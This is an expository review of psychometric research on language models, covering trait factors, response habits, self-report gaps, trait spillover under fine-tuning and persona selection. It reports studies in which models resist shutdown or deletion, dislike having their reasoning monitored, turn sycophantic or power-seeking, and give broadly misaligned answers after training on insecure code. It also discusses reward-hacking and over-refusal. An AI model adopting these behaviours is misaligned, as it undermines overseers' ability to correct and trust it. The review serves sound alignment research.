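*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared about 400 runs of each of three GPT models with answers from 365 people. One GPT model gave the same answer to some items on every run, which made a factor analysis impossible. For the other two, the usual six-domain personality model either did not converge or produced impossible correlations between domains (above 1). The six-domain model fit the human answers only moderately well.

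Runs of one model differ only by chance and by the settings the researcher varies, so factors found across those runs are weak evidence of what distinguishes that model from others. Here all the items were in one prompt, so one answer could also directly affect the next, because a model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues. The studies of many models described below avoid this by presenting each item in a new conversation.

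A factor found across many models describes how those models differ, and those differences may only reflect what their developers trained for. As with the population of clones, a cause that had the same strength in every model would produce no factor.

### One component across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, well-being and other topics. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variation and the second 12.0%. If the scores were unrelated, the first component would still explain about 8% by chance with 50 models. It would explain 47.1% if every pair of questionnaires correlated at about 0.46. The 47.1% applies only to the summary scores,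 and individual answers also vary in ways those scores leave out.

Models that scored high on the component agreed more with statements such as "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming". Plisiecki and colleagues therefore think that the component partly reflects how readily a model claims subjective experience. To check this, they had three psychology students rate 300 of the items without seeing the models' answers. Items about inner life tended to correlate more positively with the component (r = 0.23), and items that make a person look good tended to correlate more negatively (r = −0.39). Six rated properties together explained 22% of the differences between items. Social desirability therefore describes the component at least as well as claims of experience do, but neither explains most of it.

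They also asked the models to answer as a typical human would. If models differ mainly in whether they claim experiences of their own, they should disagree less when they describe someone else's. The variance between models did fall, by about 61% for a typical item. Plisiecki and colleagues then gave each model a score,

score = Σ wᵢzᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where zᵢ is the model's ordinary answer to item i, standardized across models, and wᵢ is larger the more the disagreement on that item fell. Items on which it did not fall are left out. The score correlated 0.864 with the component.

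This is weaker support than it appears, because the score and the component come from the same ordinary answers. The human simulation supplies only the weights. All the weights are positive, and disagreement probably fell on most items, so the score is close to a plain average of a model's numerical answers. A model that tends to agree with any statement would score high whatever the items were about.

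The individual items are also consistent with a habit of agreeing. The items with the strongest positive correlations include "I am confused about how I feel" and "I consider the people I work with to be my friends". Seven of the ten strongest negative correlations come from a questionnaire whose usual form uses 1 for "very true" and 4 for "very false", so agreeing gives a low number. But a habit of agreeing alone would not explain why the results differ between desirable and undesirable items.

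The component separated models even within one company. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54, on a range from −10.34 to 8.05. Models' positions were less stable than the overall structure. When the prompt asked models to answer as themselves, using whatever in their own processing came closest to the human experience, the first component still explained 41.3% of the variance, but models' ranks on the weighted score correlated only 0.48 with their ranks under the ordinary prompt.

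### Habits of answering

Questionnaires with opposite statements can separate a trait from a habit. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item questionnaire on the five domains in which roughly half of the items are reversed. "I worry about things" counts toward neuroticism, for example, and "I keep my cool" counts against it. Their model of an answer is

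answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise,

where m is the middle of the scale, θ is the trait, b is a habit of choosing high or low numbers, and k is 1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones. On a five-point scale, a respondent with a trait level of 4 and a habit of 0.5 will average 4.5 on the ordinary items and 2.5 on the reversed ones. Half the difference between these averages is 1, which puts the trait one point above the middle. Their mean is 3.5, which is 0.5 above the middle and gives the habit.

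If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on the ordinary items will have low averages on the reversed ones, but if they differ mainly in the habit, the two averages will rise and fall together. The averages correlated between −0.69 and −0.82 among 20,993 people, depending on the domain, and between +0.61 and +0.81 among the models. When this correlation is ρ, the habit accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic differences between respondents, which is 81% to 90% for the models and 9% to 16% for people.

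A habit of this kind can easily look like a common cause. Suppose it accounts for 60% of the variation in each of ten items and the trait accounts for none. If all ten items are worded in the same direction, every pair correlates 0.60, and factor analysis finds one strong factor with equal loadings. Now suppose five of the items are worded in the opposite direction and the researcher reverse-scores those five, as usual. The 20 pairs worded in the same direction still correlate 0.60, but the 25 mixed pairs correlate −0.60, so the average correlation is −0.07.

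Meyer and colleagues found almost exactly this across 29 scales and tasks, which also covered attitudes to risk. On scales with few or no reversed items, models' answers correlated 0.61 on average. On balanced scales the average fell to about zero, while people's answers stayed clearly consistent. The pattern in the models held under ten ways of asking and in both small and large models. The habit was about half as strong in the ten commercial models as in the open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, but it was still stronger than in people.

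Some models leaned toward high numbers and others toward low ones, so training models to please their users does not easily explain the habit. The remaining 10% to 19% is not necessarily personality either, because a model that always gives the more flattering answer will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", and under this method that pattern counts as a trait.

Models seem to have some individuality apart from such habits. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as how exciting, concrete or moral they are. On average, 16.9% of the variation came from how particular models rated particular words, separate from the judgments all the models shared, each model's general lean and random noise. A model's peculiarities on one quality were easier to predict from its own peculiarities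 on the other qualities than from those of other models. It is still unknown whether these peculiarities affect what a model does in conversation.

### Self-reports and behavior

Human questionnaires may include the wrong questions for models, such as questions about going to parties, which models don't do. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. A factor analysis of the 240 items in the usual agree-or-disagree format gave five factors, and the final questionnaire kept 100 items. The factors were very similar in the two halves of the runs, and each scale was highly reliable (at least 0.93).

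Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to 20 everyday requests. Three language models rated all of these replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | What high scorers report | Self-report with human ratings | Model judges with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapting to the user, giving structured answers | 0.18 | 0.59 |
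| Deference | Staying within the request, withholding judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refusing ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Original and confident opinions | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Disclaimers, preambles, offers of more help | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between the models' self-reports and human ratings was 0.09. The human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them cannot explain the low correlation. The self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, because people and model judges largely agreed about which models were guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

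Verbosity did better, but with only 25 models its true correlation could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (r = 0.12). On responsiveness, self-reports agreed with the model judges (0.53) much more than with people (0.18). That difference rests on a single uncorrected test, but if it holds up, a developer who checks models' self-reports only against other models' judgments could wrongly conclude that the self-reports are accurate.

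Differences in format may explain part of the gap. The questionnaire also had 60 items that described a situation and offered four possible responses. The models ranked quite differently on these than on the agree-or-disagree items about the same topics (average r = −0.07). A model may also answer surveys differently from users' requests, and some tendencies may have had little chance to appear in the 20 requests.

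Studies using human trait concepts found similar gaps. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites a study in which chatbots' self-reported personality correlated only weakly with users' impressions of them, except for agreeableness. In another study, researchers told models to be highly agreeable and put them in a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority orders participants to give someone electric shocks. These models disobeyed much earlier than models without such instructions. This would have been hard to predict from a questionnaire score for agreeableness.

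A factor that doesn't predict a behavior is unlikely to cause it. The guardedness factor may still reflect something real about how models describe themselves, perhaps because developers train them to present themselves in a certain way.

### What a common factor can mean

If a common factor in models' answers reflects a disposition, it should still appear when ordinary and reversed items are balanced, and it should predict what the models do. None of the factors above clearly passes both tests. Verbosity comes closest to passing the second, but its scale kept few reversed items, so a habit of agreeing could have contributed to the factor. Across models, human questionnaires seem to pick up mostly such habits, along with some socially desirable answering.

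Shared training can also produce a factor. A developer often trains its models on the same data with the same methods, so 25 models provide less information than 25 unrelated respondents. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original fell to 0.61, well below the 0.95 needed to count as the same factor.

Models from different developers learn from much the same human writing. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that one small model, Qwen 2.5, represents traits in an arrangement much like the one found in millions of human ratings, and concludes that the arrangement is present in language itself. A model's answers could therefore have a human-like structure because the model has learned which traits people mention together, even if its behavior has no such structure.

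The wording of items matters too. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving human tests to AI systems, describes an item with a loading of 0.60 on openness in people but only 0.25 in language models. Openness explains 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in models', so the item hardly measures the same thing in both. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also affected which answers models gave and whether they answered at all. The effect was relatively small for GPT-5.4 and larger for some other models.

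Researchers have also found factors among trained copies of one model and in ordinary conversations. These findings avoid some of the problems above because they don't depend on self-reports from unrelated models.

### Networks fitted to models' answers

Nobody seems to have fitted both a network model and a common-cause model to the answers of many different language models to see which better explains the correlations. The closest study is Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues' *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), which applied both methods to a 44-item questionnaire about motivation and study habits that five language models answered as simulated students. Its aim was to see whether the answers resembled those of real students, not to explain why they correlated. *PhDGPT* (De Duro, Improta and colleagues, 2024) likewise used a network of simulated academics' answers about depression,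 anxiety and stress mainly to find groups of related items.

In *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans*, Ranjan and Odegaard (2025) fitted networks to ratings of how vividly people, and characters simulated by language models, imagine various scenes and sensations. People's ratings formed clusters, for example one for each sense, while most of the networks from six language models had only one cluster. Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that models lack the memories that organize human imagination. A simpler explanation is that many of the prompts told the model its character had a vivid imagination, a weak one or none at all, which gave all of that character's ratings a common cause.

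Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, went further and tested a network by intervening. They used the answers of two small models, in many assigned roles, to draw arrows between 17 values. They then changed some values with new role prompts or by strengthening features inside the models. Values predicted to change did so in 57% to 74% of cases, depending on the model and method, while other values changed in 46% to 56%. The arrows had some predictive power, but many unpredicted changes also occurred. Role prompts changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in one of the models, so these interventions were very fat-handed. Kang and colleagues did not test whether a common cause would have predicted the changes as well.

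Fifty models are too few to estimate a useful network of 45 questionnaire scores. The network would have 990 possible edges, each a partial correlation between two scores that controls for the other 43. Chance alone would typically move these correlations by about 0.4.

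## Training a model on one trait and measuring the others

Hunter and colleagues raised one trait at a time in three language models and scored the models' answers on 23 others. The 24 traits included agreeableness, narcissism, cooperation, power-seeking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and claiming to be sentient. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B before it was trained as an assistant, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

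They used four methods to raise a trait. One was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, in this case to show the trait. Another was to put eight sample answers in the prompt. The other two changed the model's weights. In fine-tuning, the model learned from 50 sample answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote several answers to each question, a judge scored them for the trait, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

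### Building the spillover matrix

The judge was another language model, GPT-5.6-luna. It first discarded answers that revealed nothing about the trait in question and then scored the rest from 0 to 100. A model that already scores 89 has little room to rise, so the researchers stretched the ends of the scale by converting each score s to

ln((s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)).

A rise from 50 to 60 then counts as 0.40, and a rise from 89 to 99 counts as 2.14. They averaged these values over at least 100 test questions per trait and divided by the typical spread of the values for that trait. The spillover S(A→B) is the change in trait B's resulting score when they raised trait A. For each model and method, the spillovers form a matrix with one row for each trait they raised and one column for each trait they measured.

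A question meant to test honesty may also give the model a chance to be warm or cautious, which would make unrelated traits seem to move together. To reduce this problem, the researchers wrote a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to every question and scored both on all the other traits. They removed a question if its two answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait. A language model then rewrote the removed questions, and new ones filled the remaining gaps. The filter was fairly lenient, since a question could stay if its answers differed strongly on only one unintended trait.

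Not every method suited every model, which left 240 runs. The researchers excluded 24 of these because the targeted trait rose by less than 0.2. Fine-tuning did not raise neuroticism enough in any model, and in two models it failed to raise agreeableness or care for the user. The matrices therefore have gaps in the rows for some of the kindest traits, perhaps because the models already scored high on them.

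### What predicted the spillovers

The other traits changed about a quarter as much as the targeted one (a median ratio of 0.27, ignoring sign). Runs that changed the targeted trait more also tended to change the others more. Shared causes and direct links would both produce this, so the pattern of changes in the other traits is more informative than their size.

Hunter and colleagues tried several ways of predicting the pattern of spillovers from fine-tuning. The table shows how well each set of predictions matched the order of the actual spillovers, with 1 being a perfect match.

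| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with the actual spillovers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for the same trait in the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait in the same model | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning for other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait in the same model | 0.42 |
| The best forecast by another language model, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
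| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The spillover in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

The three models' results are very similar, especially given that the researchers ran each combination only once, so some of the differences must be due to chance. But all three models learned from the same 50 answers per trait. If the sample answers for narcissism also sounded reckless, every model would have learned both traits. The examples never expressed one trait alone, so the researchers can't separate the effects of such cues from links inside the models. Training for certainty lowered agreeableness by 2.2, one of the largest spillovers, perhaps because confidently worded answers also sound less friendly.

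#### The comparison with people

To make predictions from human data, the researchers matched the models' traits to human ones and gave Claude Opus 5.5 a list of known correlations between the human traits. Claude then placed every trait on six human dimensions and used these positions to estimate the missing correlations. The match between the predictions and the actual spillovers was 0.32 overall and 0.41 for the pairs that correlate most strongly in people. It was much better for changes in narcissism and power-seeking than for changes in self-preservation, where it was slightly negative.

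So models partly share the human pattern, but it is less clear that human psychology made the predictions work. Claude predicted slightly better when the researchers gave it no theory. Both kinds of forecast may have relied on a general sense of which words go together. The halo effect could also contribute, because a judge model that learned from human writing may be as prone to it as human raters.

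*Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar partial match within conversations. Shifting a model on one of the five personality domains also shifted it on the others, in the directions that human correlations predict, but by more than they predict.

### Drift

Much of the change had little to do with the targeted trait. The average effect of fine-tuning for other traits predicted the changes in untargeted traits as well as a system prompt for the targeted trait did. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning for other traits raised claims of sentience by 0.72 on average, raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, and lowered care for the user by 0.99.

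Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of a model's training as an assistant. In Qwen3.5-9B, the traits that drifted upward were mostly those on which the pretrained version scored higher than the assistant version (a rank correlation of 0.88). The model that wrote the sample answers may matter too. In an earlier experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on ordinary answers by other models, without targeting any trait. The Llama model's traits moved toward those of the model that wrote the answers, very closely when that was Qwen3-8B and hardly at all when it was Nemotron.

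However, the average effect of other trainings can include real spillover as well as drift. If most of the trainings raise one shared cause by about 0.3, the average effect on each measured trait will be 0.3 times that trait's loading on the cause, and subtracting it as drift would remove real spillover. Neutral examples are a better control. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of each model on examples that targeted no particular trait, and in Qwen3.5-9B the traits moved about half as far as in typical spillover. Claims of sentience rose by 0.15 instead of 0.72. The gap may come from causes that many targeted traits share, but exaggerated answers may also disrupt a model more than neutral ones do.

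### Testing the two explanations

#### Shared factors

Hunter and colleagues also ran a factor analysis in which each altered copy of a model counted as one respondent. They used 19 of the 24 traits and between 73 and 89 copies per model, and they first subtracted each method's average spillover, which removes most of the drift. Three factors accounted for about half of the variation:

- The first combined narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy.
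- The second had agreeableness and care for the user at one end and punitiveness at the other.
- The third combined honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics.

The factors were very similar in all three models. On an index where 1 means identical loadings, every match was at least 0.92, while matches in shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58.

This favors common causes, or at least a few broad tendencies that many kinds of training can change. It is better evidence than the factors found in questionnaires, because the copies of each model started identical and the scores came from their answers to questions rather than their self-descriptions. But a network of direct links with three dense clusters would produce similar factors, and so would sample answers with the same mixed cues. Reinforcement learning could help test the second possibility, because the model learns from its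 own answers, but the researchers pooled all four training methods in this analysis.

#### The four-way product test

Factor analysis can't show whether the spillovers have the product form that a common cause requires. Hunter and colleagues did not report the four-way test, but some of their results can illustrate it. Training for spitefulness raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 and punitiveness by 0.65. Training for cooperation raised them by 0.84 and 0.62. Under a single cause, 1.2 × 0.62 should equal 0.65 × 0.84. The products are 0.74 and 0.55, but with only one run per model, we can't tell whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

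These figures also haven't been corrected for drift. If drift raised compliance by 0.56 in all three models, as it did in Qwen3.5-9B, the effects on compliance would shrink from 1.2 and 0.84 to 0.64 and 0.28. Spitefulness training would then have 2.3 times the effect of cooperation training, instead of 1.4 times. Whether the products match would depend heavily on the drift in punitiveness, so the test is hardly worth running on uncorrected spillovers.

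A full matrix of 24 traits allows 63,756 such comparisons, although many of them overlap. Since the factor analysis found three factors, a model with a single cause would probably fail many of them. A fairer test is whether three shared causes can reproduce the corrected matrix, with each spillover as the sum of three products. The researchers have published their data, so others could run this test.

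#### Differences between methods

If a single common cause linked the traits, the training method could affect how much the other traits change, but not the sizes of those changes relative to each other. For example, if fine-tuning a model for narcissism raises power-seeking twice as much as sycophancy, reinforcement learning for narcissism should do the same. The match between the two methods was only 0.42, much lower than the match between different models fine-tuned on the same answers, which counts against one simple cause.

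The mismatch doesn't favor direct links, though. In a simple network, pushing one behavior has the same effects regardless of the method, so if each method changed only the targeted trait, the spillovers should also have matched. More likely, the methods are fat-handed in different ways, meaning they change different things besides the targeted trait. Fine-tuning teaches whatever else is in the sample answers, while reinforcement learning may teach any habit that raises the judge's score.

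#### Effects in the two directions

Some effects were much stronger in one direction than the other. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by 0.12. Across all pairs, the effect in one direction predicted the effect in the other poorly after fine-tuning (0.18) but fairly well after reinforcement learning (0.56).

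Either explanation allows one-sided effects, and drift makes the fine-tuning result even harder to interpret. Suppose that care for the user and compliance with harmful requests each raised the other by 0.3. With the drift in Qwen3.5-9B, training for care would seem to raise compliance by 0.86, while training for compliance would seem to lower care by 0.69. The 0.18 may therefore reflect drift more than the direction of any links.

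#### Traits that spread by selection

Reinforcement learning can also spread traits without a direct link or a common cause. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that for any trait that can be read off a model's answers,

change in trait = Cov(ω, s),

where s is the amount of the trait in an answer, ω is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability, and Cov is their covariance across the model's answers. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

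For example, suppose half of a model's answers earn a reward, and a training step multiplies the probability of each rewarded answer by 1.2 and of each other answer by 0.8. If 60% of the rewarded answers and 40% of the others are warm, the share of warm answers rises from 50% to 52%, even though nobody rewarded warmth. Kruis and Maris make a similar point about who ends up in a survey.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When they were right 25% of the time or less, it did not learn to follow wrong suggestions. The equation tracked these changes closely, which is unsurprising because it is true by definition for traits of this kind. It also doesn't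 explain why two traits appear in the same answers, which could be due to a common cause or a direct link.

This kind of selection might explain why reinforcement learning has more symmetrical effects. The covariance between two traits is the same in both directions, so if warm answers also tend to be patient, rewarding warmth should at first raise patience about as much as equally strong training on patience raises warmth. Fine-tuning on someone else's answers doesn't have this symmetry. Neither team has tested this explanation.

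### Two surprising spillovers

Fine-tuning a model for cooperation raised its compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and its punitiveness by 0.62, and lowered both its agreeableness and its care for the user by 0.52. Going by human correlations, a more cooperative model should instead be kinder and less willing to help with harm.

Some of this is probably drift, which in Qwen3.5-9B lowered care for the user by more than cooperation training did across the three models. If compliance also drifted by a similar amount in all three, cooperation itself may account for only a third of the 0.84. That third could come from a direct link, if going along with other people makes a model less likely to refuse, or from a shared cause, if both express a general readiness to do what others want. To test whether compliance is what raises punitiveness, a developer could add refusals of harmful requests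 to the cooperation examples, so that compliance stays where it was. If punitiveness still rose, compliance could not be the cause of that rise.

The second surprise is that training a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest effect that any harmless-seeming trait had on a worrying one. The three factors don't explain this, because self-preservation had almost no loading on any of them, though claims of sentience had a moderate loading of 0.54 on the first. Drift may have contributed, since training on many harmless traits raised self-preservation, but the next largest effect (from rule-based ethics) was only 0.57.

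The link between the two traits therefore seems fairly specific. A model that describes itself as having feelings may then answer as if it had something to lose, which would be a direct link. But sentient machines in stories often fear being switched off. If training makes the model enact that kind of character, the persona is a common cause of both traits, though a narrower one than the three factors.

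### Models trained to claim consciousness

James Chua and colleagues studied this kind of spillover in *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026) by fine-tuning models to claim to be conscious. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), the models then expressed dislike of having their reasoning monitored and sadness about being shut down. They also said they wanted lasting memory and more autonomy, and claimed to deserve moral consideration. None of these preferences appeared in the training text. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open-weight models, and the models remained cooperative on practical tasks.

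The claim of consciousness may directly cause each preference. For example, a model that describes itself as conscious may infer that deleting its memory would be a loss. Alternatively, the training may select a persona that produces both the claim and the preferences. Either explanation fits what Chua and colleagues found. Training a model only to want lasting memory could help distinguish them. The claim and the other preferences should all become more common if this training strengthens a shared persona, but should not change if the only links run from the claim to the preferences.

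In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights, and others learned that they were the running process, the model family, the model's goal or its preferences. The statements explained what would end each kind of self, but the researchers removed anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment.

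They then asked each version to approve or reject a proposal to end one of these five things. Every version became more likely to protect whatever it had learned to identify with. Rejections rose by 45 percentage points for the models that identified with their weights and by 52 for those that identified with the running process, but only by 8 for those that identified with their goal. When the proposal was to end one of the other four things, rejections fell in 14 of the 20 cases. A general self-protective persona should have made the models protect all five things more, so this result suggests that identifying with something directly influences the preference for protecting it.

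A further test supports the same conclusion. Models that identified with their weights usually rejected a plan to delete them, but approved being shut down in 74% of cases when an identical copy would take over, compared with only 18% when an unrelated model would. These results look like the logical links that Cramer and colleagues included in their networks, because if a model is its weights, it doesn't end while a copy exists.

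The trained models also showed some broader change. The original models never approved making a copy of an unrelated system that served no purpose, while the trained versions approved it in 13% to 29% of cases. Hao and Ho trained each version only once and measured choices between fixed options, not actions. Beliefs about consciousness may work differently, because being conscious doesn't imply wanting any particular thing, though a persona could still link a belief that one is conscious to particular wants.

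Ishikawa and colleagues used a different control for drift. They rewarded small models for expressing feelings and a sense of self, and trained a second copy of each with the rewards reversed. Subtracting one copy's scores from the other's removes any drift the two share. Among the remaining differences, the models rewarded for these expressions were more resistant to questions that invite sycophancy, but also less truthful. This design suits reinforcement learning well because the researcher only has to flip the sign of the reward.

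### Rewarding many good traits at once

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether good behavior spreads as widely as bad behavior can. They wrote realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run. A comparison model received the same amount of training without them.

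The trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers had not used in training, by 9.1 percentage points on average. For example, it was less deceptive and cheated less on programming tasks. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

The comparison model rules out drift from reinforcement learning in general as the cause, and another control rules out the conversations themselves. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, scores improved significantly on none of ten representative evaluations, compared with seven when they rewarded the beneficial traits. More frequent refusals explain some of the gains but not most of them. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, and the comparison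 model refused 13.2%. On questions both models answered, the trained model still scored higher in 19 of 20 evaluations, although seven of those measured traits it had been trained on.

In another run, all the added conversations were about health. That model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including one in which models could cheat on impossible programming tasks. This generalization is striking, but it is weaker evidence about links between traits. Training on the health conversations rewarded several traits at once, and truthfulness about medicine may have carried over to truthfulness about code. The researchers would have had to reward each of the 15 traits separately, and measure all of them each time, to find out whether one trait raised another.

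Jagadeesh and colleagues think good behavior may depend on relatively few underlying tendencies. They compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations and found that the first principal component explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. It explained about as much after they removed differences in general ability. But the average correlation between evaluations was only 0.11, and the models share much of their training because they come from one company. Some common tendency probably exists among these models, but it doesn't explain most of the variation in their behavior.

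## Shared internal directions in language models

Researchers infer a person's extraversion from behavior, but they can't remove it to see whether talkativeness and cheerfulness still go together. They can do something close to this with a language model by looking inside it for a candidate common cause, removing or strengthening that cause, and checking which behaviors change.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. We can picture the list as an arrow in a space with one axis for each number. An activation direction is a line in that space along which the arrows shift when the model shows some trait. To find one, researchers usually average the activations over answers that show the trait, average them over answers that don't, and subtract. If h is the list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to length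 1, then

removing the direction gives h − (h · v)v,

adding to it gives h + cv,

where h · v is the amount of h that lies along v, and c is a strength that the researcher chooses. Take h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The amount along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has nothing left along v. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

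If the direction is a common cause, adding to it should raise each behavior in proportion to that behavior's loading. Removing it during training should stop the spillover, but the model could still learn the behavior in the training examples, because each behavior has its own residual in the common-cause equation.

### Emergent misalignment

Most of this research concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of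 the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or praising Nazi ideology. The original model never gave such answers. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned, the rate was about 50%.

The rate depends heavily on the questions. It was only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*).

A control experiment counts against the simplest direct link, in which writing insecure code itself causes the other behaviors. When the user in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for educational purposes, training on the same code did not produce similar misalignment. Writing such code therefore can't be enough to cause the misalignment.

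A single cause behind all bad behavior doesn't fit the evidence well either. Betley and colleagues also compared their insecure-code models with models trained to comply with harmful requests, using other researchers' methods. The models trained to comply did so without becoming broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.

### The persona selection model

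*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out in full the idea that fine-tuning mostly selects one of the characters a model learned in pretraining. The paper calls the selected character the Assistant, which is the one that answers users, and treats each training example as evidence about it. Competent, honest assistants rarely slip security flaws into code, so training a model on code with such flaws makes a malicious or sarcastic character more likely, along with that character's other traits.

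Such evidence can add up quickly. Suppose a model gives a careful character a probability of 99% and a malicious one 1%. The malicious character would add a flaw in 80% of cases and the careful one in 5%, so each flawed answer multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 16. After two flawed answers, the odds are 256 to 99, or a probability of about 72%. If the user has asked for flawed code, both characters would provide it, so the odds hardly change, which matches the result of the control experiment.

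With only two characters, this account also predicts the product form that the four-way test looks for. Suppose the malicious character deceives people in 60% of relevant situations and is cruel in 30%, compared with 10% and 5% for the careful one. If training raises the probability of the malicious character by 0.2, deception rises by 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 and cruelty by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Any training that changes only this probability will change deception twice as much as cruelty. With a third, sarcastic character, that ratio is no longer fixed, because some training may favor the sarcastic character and some the malicious one. The persona selection model allows for many characters, so it is closer to a theory of several shared causes than of one.

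The evidence from the control experiment is also not entirely consistent. When Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases. The same code with an educational purpose led to 4.5% to 8.0%, whereas the theory predicts a lower rate for the educational version. A more sensitive measure, based on how the first step of training changes the probabilities of good and bad answers, showed a small difference in the expected direction.

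Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, all goal-directed behavior comes from the Assistant, and the rest of the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other extreme, the model has its own aims and only plays the Assistant, which Marks and colleagues illustrate with the popular image of a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a mask. In between, training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters.

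They illustrate the switch with a model that can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to imitate a lying Alice or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching would mislead users even though neither character lied, so a researcher who studied only the characters' traits would miss the cause.

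In one of their own experiments, Marks and colleagues found that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message about a coin flip, in which heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water supply. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model usually showed no preference. The Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, or the preference may belong to the model itself. Marks and colleagues also warn that current methods may be best at finding the parts of a model that resemble human characters, which would make their theory look better supported than it is.

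### Finding and steering persona features

If training selects a character, something inside the model should represent that character. OpenAI researchers searched for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller program that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long catalog (*Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, 2025). They built the catalog from the pretrained model underlying GPT-4o and looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers.

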